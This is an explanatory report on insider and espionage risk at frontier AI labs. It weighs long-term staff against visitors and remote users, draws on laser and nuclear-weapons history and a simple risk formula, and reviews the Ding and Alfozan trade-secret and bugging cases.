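# Foreign nationals inside AI labs: long-term access, brief visits and remote use

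## Who is inside the AI labs and what kinds of access they have

Frontier AI labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable AI models. The best known belong to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all American firms. They hire researchers from all over the world, receive foreign visitors, and sell online access to their models to customers abroad. Governments now regard those models as a military and economic asset, so each of these contacts raises the security question of what the foreigner could learn or take, and whether it could end up with a rival state. In the American debate, the rival is usually China.

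A researcher who works in a lab for two years probably poses more risk than a guest who spends an afternoon there. Part of that risk comes from having time to learn, and part comes from having an account that opens the lab's systems, which a new engineer may get within a week. Someone who only logs in to the lab's model from abroad is hard to place on this scale, because that person may do so every day for years without seeing a single internal document.

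*Embedded access* means working at a lab for months or years with rights to use its systems, as employees, contractors and long-term guest researchers do. *Limited exposure* means brief or narrow contact without those rights, such as a tour, a meeting or a short visit. Remote use fits neither definition.

### What a lab has to lose

A lab's most valuable single asset is its *model weights*, the files of numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has these files can run the model on their own machines, without paying the lab or facing the restrictions it puts on public users. Taking the weights means copying them over the network or onto a storage device, which requires an account with permission to read them or a break-in that captures one. A visitor cannot memorise the weights or photograph them off a screen.

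*Algorithmic secrets* are the unpublished methods, code and experimental results that make training cheaper or models better. They are harder to protect than weights because they exist both in files and in people's memories. Someone can copy training code much as they would copy weights, and the files are far smaller. But a useful result can also be short enough to pass on in a sentence. If a lab has spent months finding out that a promising method fails at large scale, a competitor who hears this in conversation saves those months, and the leak leaves no trace in computer logs.

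The remaining asset is a lab's plans and business information: what it is working on, when it will launch, and who its partners and big customers are. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, argues a spy doesn't need the model and can simply find these things out. She has a point about how easy this is, since an overheard meeting or a whiteboard visible from the corridor may be enough. But such information quickly loses its value, as a launch date does once the product is out.

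### From a tour to a cloud account

| Kind of access | Can see | Can copy | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tour or meeting | Reception areas, slides, whatever people say aloud | Notes, memories, perhaps a photograph | Nothing |
| Short technical visit (days) | Demonstrations, results and code that the hosts choose to show | Notes and handouts | Nothing, unless a host lends an account |
| Internship or guest post (months) | One team's code, documents and experiments | Files that the account can open | The code and experiments of a project |
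| Contractor | Whatever the task needs, from a list of model answers to a server room | Files that the task requires | The systems that the contract covers |
| Employee | Internal documents, code, often unreleased models | Code, results, outputs of internal models | Code, training runs, tests |
| Employee with rights to weights | All of that, plus the weight files | The model itself | The model and its safeguards |
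| Remote user | The model's answers | The answers, in bulk | Nothing inside the lab |
| Cloud customer | Its own programs and data on rented machines | Its own work | Its own software, including any model it trains |

The rows give what each position normally involves. Labs differ, and they say little in public about what interns and contractors can open.

OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps its private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), an account of Financial Times reporting. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the companies' plans, so the details are second-hand.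 Still, they suggest that working for a company does not by itself give someone an insider's access. A senior vice-president from another part of Meta who visits the building with permission has access closer to that of a guest on a tour than to that of the most junior researcher who works there.

A visitor on a short technical visit sees what the host decides to show. An intern differs in having a login, and can look for things nobody thought to show and return the next morning with a better question. Contractors are hard to place on this scale because the word covers both people who grade model answers from home and engineers who maintain the servers that hold the weights. Time under contract is a poor guide to what either could take.

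Access varies just as much among employees. Just Security's article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* grades employees by the harm their access would allow, and does not consider length of service. It calls for light checks on most employees and deeper checks on those who query unreleased models or test whether a model would help with a cyberattack or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The strictest checks are for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. Unreleased models need the extra care because they are typically more capable and less restricted than the public versions, and can produce on request technical information that the lab never had on file.

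Some of those people can also do harm without taking anything. An engineer with the right permissions could weaken a safeguard, spoil a training run or leave a vulnerability in the code for an outsider to use later, and bag searches at the exit would not detect it. An afternoon guest has almost no way to do this, and neither does a remote user, at least through ordinary use of the product.

People inside the building usually get wider permissions the longer they stay, but a remote subscriber can use a model for years and see only its answers. A rival that collects enough of those answers can train its own model to imitate the first, a technique called *distillation*. Anthropic named distillation among its reasons in September 2025, when it barred organisations more than 50 percent owned by entities in China and other states that it considers adversarial, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars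 Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reported. Companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were already barred, but some had kept buying through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* adds that some users in China reach American chatbots through VPNs, services that disguise where a user is.

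The term "cloud customer" covers two kinds of customer. The first rents computing power, meaning chips in someone else's data centre, and runs its own software on them. This gives it none of a lab's secrets, and the worry is about what it builds. The second kind uses a lab's model remotely, but buys that use through a cloud company. Anthropic warned that its ownership rule could affect the second kind of customer too.

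### How many of the staff are foreign

Press reports use several terms interchangeably that have different meanings. *Foreign-born* refers to birthplace and can include someone who became a US citizen thirty years ago. *Foreign-educated* refers to a school or degree and can cover an American who took a master's at Oxford. A *foreign national* in the United States is anyone without US citizenship, including a permanent resident (green card holder). *Foreign person*, a term in US export law, is narrower because it also excludes permanent residents and protected persons such as refugees and asylees. The OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in a conference room in 2026 is, according to Mint, a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the US. That makes him a foreign national but not a foreign person.

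The narrow term matters because of export control, the licensing of sensitive goods and knowledge before they leave a country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items that also have military uses. Under the EAR's *deemed-export* rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so a conversation in a San Francisco office can require a licence. BIS used the same category in June 2026, when it demanded a licence for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

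There is no published count of foreign persons at the labs. The most frequently quoted number, 70 percent, comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a July 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Voices of Innovation* lists the 100 people at US institutions with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a measure that combines the two. The lists include 217 different people, 70 percent of whom were foreign-born or foreign-educated. China was the most common place of origin (50 people), followed by India (14), the United Kingdom (10) and Taiwan (9). In September 2022, 87 percent of this foreign-born or foreign-educated group still had a post at a US institution.

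The study is a poor guide to the labs for two reasons. First, about 74 percent of the 217 held their main post at a university when they published the work in question. Second, its definition is broad enough to include anyone with a foreign birthplace, high school or degree, and CSET makes no claim about anyone's immigration status. The people on the lists were also mostly late in their careers or retired, so they had plenty of time to get a green card or a passport. The study cites a finding that about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of leading American AI doctoral programmes planned to apply for one or the other. The share of foreign persons in that group must therefore be well below 70 percent, though it might be quite different in a lab full of recent graduates.

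*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, covers a younger and wider population. It classifies researchers with papers at the December 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, by the country of their first degree. At US institutions, researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75 percent of this top tier, up from 58 percent in 2019. Chinese researchers made up 38 percent and Americans 37 percent, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*, so about 63 percent had taken their first degree abroad. Worldwide, China's share of the top tier rose from 29 to 47 percent over the same three years.

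The one-point Chinese lead within the United States is not statistically meaningful. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports a sample of 186 papers with 867 authors and a margin of error of 7 percent, which is larger for any subgroup. The tracker also uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough proxy for origin. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* cites Ricky Wang, a member of the core technical team behind OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China and finished high school in Nanjing but took his first degree at Berkeley, so the method would count him as American. An engineer who took a first degree in Beijing and naturalised long ago would still count as Chinese. MacroPolo (2020) nonetheless used "immigrants or foreign nationals" to mean people working outside the country of their first degree. The 2023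 tracker uses "foreign nationals" in a similar way, although its data do not include citizenship.

Newer figures attributed to MacroPolo are suspect. Just Security cites the think tank for the claims that 38 percent of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences took their first degree in China and that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. Both numbers match a web page labelled version 3.0 of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which is on a different site from the 2023 edition. The page presents China's 38 percent as the latest point in a steady rise, which is hard to reconcile with the 47 percent that MacroPolo had found two years earlier. The same site carries an article credited to Ma, Sheehan and Zwetsloot (2020), *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, which is dated June 2020 but discusses a conference held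 in 2024. Unless MacroPolo confirms the newer numbers, the 2023 tracker is the latest edition that is safe to cite.

Treating "foreign-born" as if it meant "foreign national" leads to wrong conclusions about policy. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading labs "runs up to 70 percent", and infer that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most of the labs' engineers out of their own best models. That does not follow, because every naturalised citizen in the 70 percent would keep access, and so would every green-card holder if the ban applied to foreign persons. The 70 percent also looks like CSET's university-heavy figure applied to a different group of people.

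Visa records come closer to the legal category, since someone working on an H-1B, the temporary visa for specialised jobs, is normally a foreign person. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 H-1B beneficiaries for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Some of them may have since left or obtained green cards, and the count excludes foreign staff on other visas. The trend is clearer than the number of foreign staff. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAi are filing for more H 1B* reports that Anthropic had 59 certified H-1B applications in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, up from 10 a year earlier, and OpenAI had 63, up from 20, while Google's fell by 64 percent.

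The labs have personnel records that would show how many foreign nationals they employ, but they don't publish the numbers. Anthropic came closest in October 2026, when it warned investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that changes to immigration policy may make it harder to recruit and keep highly qualified staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). A company that hired few foreigners probably wouldn't list that as a risk.

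## What can be learned in a day and what takes months

A new engineer can read a lab's internal documents in the first week and still need months to become good at the work. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, distinguish between explicit and tacit knowledge. In their definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, *explicit knowledge* is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and send as a document or computer file. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people acquire by working together and cannot fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do and hardly anyone can explain.

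A short visit is nearly harmless if a lab's advantage is mostly tacit, and even a stolen archive is then worth less than it seems. When the advantage is mostly explicit, the files a person can open and the conversations they can overhear matter much more than how long they stay.

### Learning to build a laser

The classic evidence comes from the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins traced how seven British laboratories learned to build one. A Canadian defence laboratory had first run a TEA laser in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Since money and materials were not much of an obstacle, the laser is a good case for studying knowledge by itself.

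In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, even with access to internal reports and unpublished drafts. Laboratories learned the technique by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had a working laser, or by sending someone to work there. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who knew the details but had never built a laser, and both failed.

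Part of the trouble was that the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a laboratory that followed this advice found impossible. Another British team filed the electrodes into shape using rough templates, an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

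Short visits can also transfer know-how, especially when they are repeated. Collins mapped twelve transfers of laser-building knowledge between laboratories, and only four involved someone moving to the source laboratory for a long period, for example on a fellowship or student placement. The other eight relied on visits and phone calls. A single visit often wasn't enough to produce a working laser, so people went back or phoned with more questions. How many visits they needed depended partly on how much they already knew. A security office that logs each visit as a separate brief contact could therefore miss that the visits together amount to a long apprenticeship, and a specialist from a rival lab will learn more from the same tour than a novice will.

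Some scientists told Collins that they limited what visitors learned by answering questions truthfully but volunteering nothing, since a visitor would often not know what to ask. This works much less well on a colleague who is in the room every day and sees what people do when the equipment fails.

Collins was careful about generalizing his result. He picked a new, experimental field because tacit knowledge is easier to see there, and he calls that field untypical of science as a whole.

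### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, and compared the nuclear programmes of different countries. In the version in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines*, a designer says a recruit with a background in the right physics takes "five years to become useful", and full training may take ten. One designer had tried to write down everything he knew in a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. New designers learned by working alongside senior ones, who checked their simulations and their readings of test results.

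These people had an interest in saying that their skills were irreplaceable. Some of the testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and MacKenzie says it should perhaps be treated with some skepticism.

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team decided to copy it, but no member of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it, joined them. They still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said that his scientists and engineers had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

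The four years can't be attributed entirely to what the documents lacked, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. The documents did help by giving the team the confidence to pursue fewer designs in parallel. The British case suggests that experienced people are not enough either. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, but MacKenzie and Spinardi note that Britain's attempt to copy it also took longer than the original project.

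The first tests outside the United States are more direct evidence against a strong version of the theory, in which nobody could build a bomb without learning from someone who had. If that were true, newcomers' first tests should often have failed. MacKenzie acknowledges that they all seem to have succeeded, mostly without much personal contact with earlier programmes. The failures were at Livermore, whose first two tests, in 1953, fizzled even though staff with security clearance could read Los Alamos's files. But Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of core instead of copying, so its failures are little evidence of how useful the files were.

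Good documents help a competent team avoid some mistakes, but the team still has to do most of the practical work. It can succeed without a teacher if it has enough time and money, which a state-backed AI programme might well have.

### Which contacts the Pentagon worried about

By the mid-1970s the US government had to decide which commercial contacts with communist countries to restrict. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) is usually called the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who chaired the task force. It ranks 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they work. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, rank highest, followed by licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, technical exchanges with ongoing contact, and training. Commercial literature and trade exhibits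 rank lowest.

Commercial visits rank low, at twelfth, but above the sale of finished products without operating data. The task force thought a visit could fill a specific gap in the other side's knowledge, and told companies to be careful about what they gave away.

According to the task force, the best channels let the receiver ask for information, try it out, and ask again when a new problem comes up, usually for several years. A junior employee does much the same. The receiver also needs competent people and adequate equipment of its own, or the teaching has little effect.

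The ranking is the opinion of industry executives and officials, and the task force called it "obviously arbitrary". It carries some weight because four subcommittees, covering airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, produced very similar rankings. The task force cared most about design and manufacturing know-how and much less about research, because a research result was a long way from a working jet engine. This reasoning applies less to AI, where a researcher can sometimes try a new training method the same afternoon they learn about it.

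The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), known as the Corson report after the panel's chairman, examined universities and scientific exchanges. The panel found that the Soviet Union gave intelligence assignments to some of its exchange visitors, and some visitors from the Soviet bloc had clearly gone beyond their agreed fields of study. But the panel saw no documented case of serious loss that resulted directly from open scientific communication. Equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and resale through other countries had done more damage.

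The National Academies panel made an exception for know-how, which it said rarely passes in writing or in a short conversation and takes long, hands-on work to acquire. It was therefore concerned about foreign visitors who spent time working directly on projects with near-term military uses. For a small "gray area" of sensitive but unclassified research, the panel would have let the government bar nationals of designated countries from taking part in projects it funded, but not from entering the buildings or attending classes. This is close to the distinction between embedded access and limited exposure, because the restriction depended on whether a person worked on the project.

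The panel's reassuring findings apply only weakly to AI labs. The panel was reassured partly because Soviet weapons designers were conservative and secrecy cut them off from Soviet scientists, so new research reached them slowly. A competing AI company does not have this problem. The panel was also writing about places where researchers expected to publish their results, but the results that matter most to an AI lab are those it does not publish.

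### Sorting AI assets by the time needed to take them

Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to learn frontier AI research, so the comparison with lasers and bombs is an inference. Debugging large training runs is probably the best candidate for a tacit skill. When a run on thousands of chips starts to go wrong, the cause may be bad data, a faulty machine or a poorly chosen setting, or the problem may go away on its own. Records show what the team did, but they are less likely to show which warning signs an experienced engineer looked at and ignored. Choosing experiments is similar, since many ideas work on a small model and fail on a large one, and people get better at guessing which ones will fail by watching many of them do so.

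A reasonable guess is that either skill takes months to learn. Both may be quicker to learn than nuclear weapons design, because software gives faster feedback than nuclear tests and computers log much of what happens. But a researcher at a company with few chips can't practise on the largest training runs, and working at a frontier lab is one of the few ways to get that experience.

Some algorithmic secrets can be learned from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

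Even less information has to pass if the secret is only that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record. Once one lab has made a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and put their effort into reproducing it. Something like this happened with the TEA laser. Its inventors had persisted despite being told that the principle could not work, and most British scientists learned that it did from a short note in *New Scientist*. The note was no use as a guide to building the laser.

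The times in this table are rough estimates for a recipient who already knows the field.

| Asset | Contact needed to take it | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| News that a method works or fails | One sentence | The method, if it works |
| A key result or setting | A short conversation or a look at a screen | Code and a model to use it on |
| Training code and experiment records | Minutes of copying, with an account that can open them | People who understand why the team made its choices |
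| Model weights | Minutes to hours of copying, with permission to read them | Chips to run the model, and the skill to train the next one |
| Skill in debugging large runs | Months of shared work | Chips and data |
| Judgement about which experiments to try | Months or years of shared work | Chips and a team to run them |

The time needed to copy a model's weights out of a lab depends on the speed of the connection. For example, a one-terabyte file would take about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, and about 22 hours at a hundredth of that speed. A lab that limits the speed of outgoing traffic has more time to notice the copying.

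Copying weights or code usually takes less time than getting access to them. Someone may work at a lab for a year before getting an account that lets them copy the files in ten minutes. Length of service therefore matters for weights and code as well as for tacit skill, but here the time goes into earning permission, which a lab can withhold without shortening anyone's employment. A lab can't withhold tacit skill in the same way, because any researcher who is useful to the team will learn how it works.

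Stolen weights may also supply some of the skill a thief lacks, because a model that is good at programming and analysing experiments could help the thief debug their own training runs. A bomb diagram couldn't help in this way, so the historical cases may overstate how much of the work a thief would have to repeat.

How much a rival gains from any of this depends on how much of a lab's lead comes from its secrets. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), at MIT, used data on 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 to separate the effect of computing power from the effects of release date and developer. They found that some developers get better performance from the same amount of compute. At the frontier, however, greater training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance, and developers' proprietary techniques mattered much less. A rival without enough chips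 would therefore gain less from a leaked method than one might expect.

Tacit skill could be essential even if it explains few of the differences between companies at the frontier. Any company that can train a frontier model already employs people who know how to manage enormous training runs, so comparing these companies can't show what would happen to one that lacked such people.

*How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, is also sceptical about the value of secrets. It argues that advances in algorithms and architecture have historically been the least important kind of insider knowledge. The evidence it gives is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not that far behind closed ones despite having less compute and worse data. The post is partly about whether insider knowledge matters for safety, which is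 a different question from how much a competitor would pay for it.

The gap may also be small because secrets get out quickly. Epoch AI lists gossip, job changes and reconstruction from public information as ways for knowledge to reach labs with less computing power. Keeping foreign researchers out protects little if there are few secrets. If the gap is small because researchers talk and change jobs, there is something to protect, but most of it may be leaving through channels unrelated to nationality.

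### Adding up the days

Some of the concern about long stays is simply that more days bring more chances for something to go wrong. A standard formula shows how quickly this adds up. Let *p* be the chance of a loss on one day, and suppose that it is the same every day and that the days are independent. The chance of getting through one day without a loss is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* days is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one loss is whatever remains:

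1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To illustrate with invented numbers, if *p* is 0.0001, the risk is 0.01 percent for a guest who stays one day and about 4.9 percent for an employee who works 500 days, or roughly two years. A visitor who has come to steal something and has a 5 percent chance of succeeding that day poses about the same risk in one day as the ordinary employee does in two years.

That comparison can mislead readers who forget how rare such visitors may be. If one visitor in 1,000 is a thief of this kind and the rest are harmless, the average risk per visitor is about 0.015 percent, still far below the employee's 4.9 percent. Screening guests is still worthwhile because it might catch that one visitor.

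The formula is also less informative about long stays than it seems, because it uses a constant daily risk, and the actual risk changes as a person stays. It counts only total days, so 500 guests who each come for one day have the same combined risk, 4.9 percent, as one employee who comes for 500 days. If the daily risk were constant, a lab would only need to limit the total number of days that outsiders spend in the building.

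The employee's daily risk can rise as the lab comes to trust them. Suppose it is one in 10,000 for the first 250 days, then triples when a promotion brings access to more valuable systems. The risk over the 500 days is then about 9.5 percent, compared with 4.9 percent without the promotion, and three quarters of it falls in the second year. A lab could avoid most of this increase by granting the new rights only for the tasks that need them.

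Monitoring can reduce the risk from long-term employees. After a year, the lab knows which files an employee normally opens and at what hours, so a sudden bulk download stands out. It has no such history for a guest or a new recruit. Monitoring is less effective against someone who patiently copies a little at a time during ordinary work, and it can't stop someone from remembering a result and repeating it in conversation.

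Intent is a bigger problem for the formula, because people don't decide at random each day whether to steal, so the risks on different days aren't independent. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 intends to steal and the other 999 would never leak anything, even by accident. Then the risk from an employee picked at random can't rise above 0.1 percent, however long that person stays. Real staff are somewhere between this example and the formula, since honest people make mistakes and someone who arrived with no bad intentions may later come under pressure or receive an offer. But for deliberate theft, finding out who is likely to do it could matter much more than counting days.

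Finally, the formula does not account for the size of a loss. Suppose the loss would be model weights worth $1 billion in the employee's case and a research result worth $10 million in the visiting thief's. The two have almost the same chance of causing a loss, but the expected cost is about $49 million for the employee and $500,000 for the visitor.

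## What the known espionage cases show about length of access

Whether a lab should worry about whom it hires or about what happens to people once they are inside depends on whether thieves mostly arrive with a plan or form one later. Court cases are the best evidence of when thieves form their plans, because prosecutors have to establish dates. The two best-documented cases at frontier AI companies are against Linwei Ding at Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI. A jury has convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets. Alfozan denies the charge against him and has not yet stood trial.

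### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in May 2019, and prosecutors say his thefts began three years later, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He worked on software for Google's supercomputing data centres. When the US Department of Justice announced the first charges in 2024, it said Google had given him access for this job to confidential information about the centres' hardware and software.

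He therefore did not need to break into anything. From spring 2022 to spring 2023, he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

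Only part of this haul was trade secrets. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that 105 pages contained them, while the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to more than 2,000 pages. The two figures would be compatible if 105 were the number of documents. The secrets covered Google's custom AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but not model weights.

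Ding's defence argued that many employees and contractors at Google could open much of the same material. The jury convicted him anyway, but if the defence was right about this, someone could have copied those documents in their first months at the company. Ding's three years there added experience with the technology, which he offered to investors along with the files. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and a document from his own start-up advertised "experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform".

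An outside opportunity seems to explain the timing of Ding's uploads better than a promotion does. He began uploading in May 2022, and around June he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, and he hadn't told Google about either one.

Google did not question the engineer until December 2023, when it asked about a new upload to another personal account, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. He replied that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted all copies. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December.

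The Wire China reports that Google's security staff received a tip on 29 December about his activities in Beijing, where he had presented himself to investors as the head of a Chinese company. Google then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Evidence of them had been in Google's logs for more than a year. Security footage also showed that another employee had been scanning the engineer's badge at the office while he was in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

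In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. The evidence that Ding wanted to work with entities controlled by the Chinese government came mainly from the autumn of 2023, and the judge did not accept it as proof of what Ding had intended when he copied the files months earlier.

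On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The judge considered the guideline range of zero to six months too lenient. Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

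### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026 staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there around 28 September. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to enter it or attend meetings there, according to the criminal complaint as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

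The alleged bugging therefore went beyond the access his job gave him, but the job would still have been useful. According to the complaint, he used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and the whereabouts of its leaders. On 5 October he went into the room and appeared to look behind the television, and security staff found his unattended bag elsewhere with a second, similar recorder in it (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*).

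A guest could plug a recorder into a television in a few seconds, but would have trouble finding out which room to choose and more trouble coming back to collect the device. An employee can do both almost from the start, so Alfozan's badge and login may have mattered more than the 14 months he had spent at OpenAI.

Prosecutors say investigators found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report, attributes more than 160 hours of audio to the recorder in the conference room. If that recorder was there only from 28 to 30 September, at most 72 hours, some of the audio must have come from other recorders or from an earlier attempt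 in the same room. Prosecutors also say his phone contained photographs of at least one other hidden recorder, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

OpenAI says it has no indication that the employee improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, the loss consists of conversations about research and business. Prosecutors say in a filing that he also had photographs of a partnership document marked "confidential", according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

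Whether he was working for anyone else is still disputed. In October prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly urged him to come home and join a Saudi AI initiative, and that he had agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares vested. Agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. In November prosecutors also alleged that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. Antena 3 reported that these included the communications minister and that Alfozan had searched for internal information about OpenAI's meetings with that ministry.

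Yet the same prosecutors had told the court a week earlier that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At that hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This is a weaker claim than theft, since an engineer could have such material for legitimate reasons.

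The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Alfozan had held a green card since September 2020, and Ding got his in 2021, the year before he started copying. Because both were permanent residents, the deemed-export rule would not have required OpenAI or Google to get a licence before showing them anything.

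### When insiders begin

Alfozan's alleged plan to wait for his shares fits a common pattern, since people often decide when to leave for financial reasons. Many insiders take things when they leave. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, who had joined in 2024 and worked on its chatbot, Grok. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files in July 2025, after he had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. The company says it discovered the copying by reviewing its logs after he resigned. In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI, but this early order did not decide whether the accusations were true.

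Access can continue after an employee leaves. Apple has sued OpenAI over its hiring of Apple employees, and claims that two of them, Tan and Liu, opened internal Apple files after leaving. OpenAI replies that Apple encourages staff to use personal iCloud accounts for work and escorts them out as soon as they resign, leaving them no time to separate their own files from the company's, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself to Blame in Trade-Secret Fight*.

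*Insider Threat Control* (Hanley and Montelibano, 2011) drew on a database of insider crimes at CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The database included more than 80 thefts of intellectual property, and many of the thieves had taken at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving. This suggests that a lab should check what departing staff have copied, however long they have worked there.

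The words "at least some" matter, though. Ding fits the pattern because he uploaded files 24 days before he resigned, but he had taken most of what he stole more than seven months before he left. A check limited to his last month would have caught only the end of the theft. The database is also old and covers ordinary American companies, not AI labs.

Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union a diagram of the plutonium bomb, had been passing secrets since 1941, three years before he reached Los Alamos. He was born in Germany but had become a citizen of Britain, a close ally, in 1942. He arrived in August 1944 as a member of the British mission, something like a long-term guest researcher. By February 1945 he was reporting on the laboratory's work to his courier, and staying until 1946 gave him more to report. American codebreakers identified him from intercepted Soviet messages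 in 1949. He confessed in January 1950 and served nine years of a 14-year sentence in Britain.

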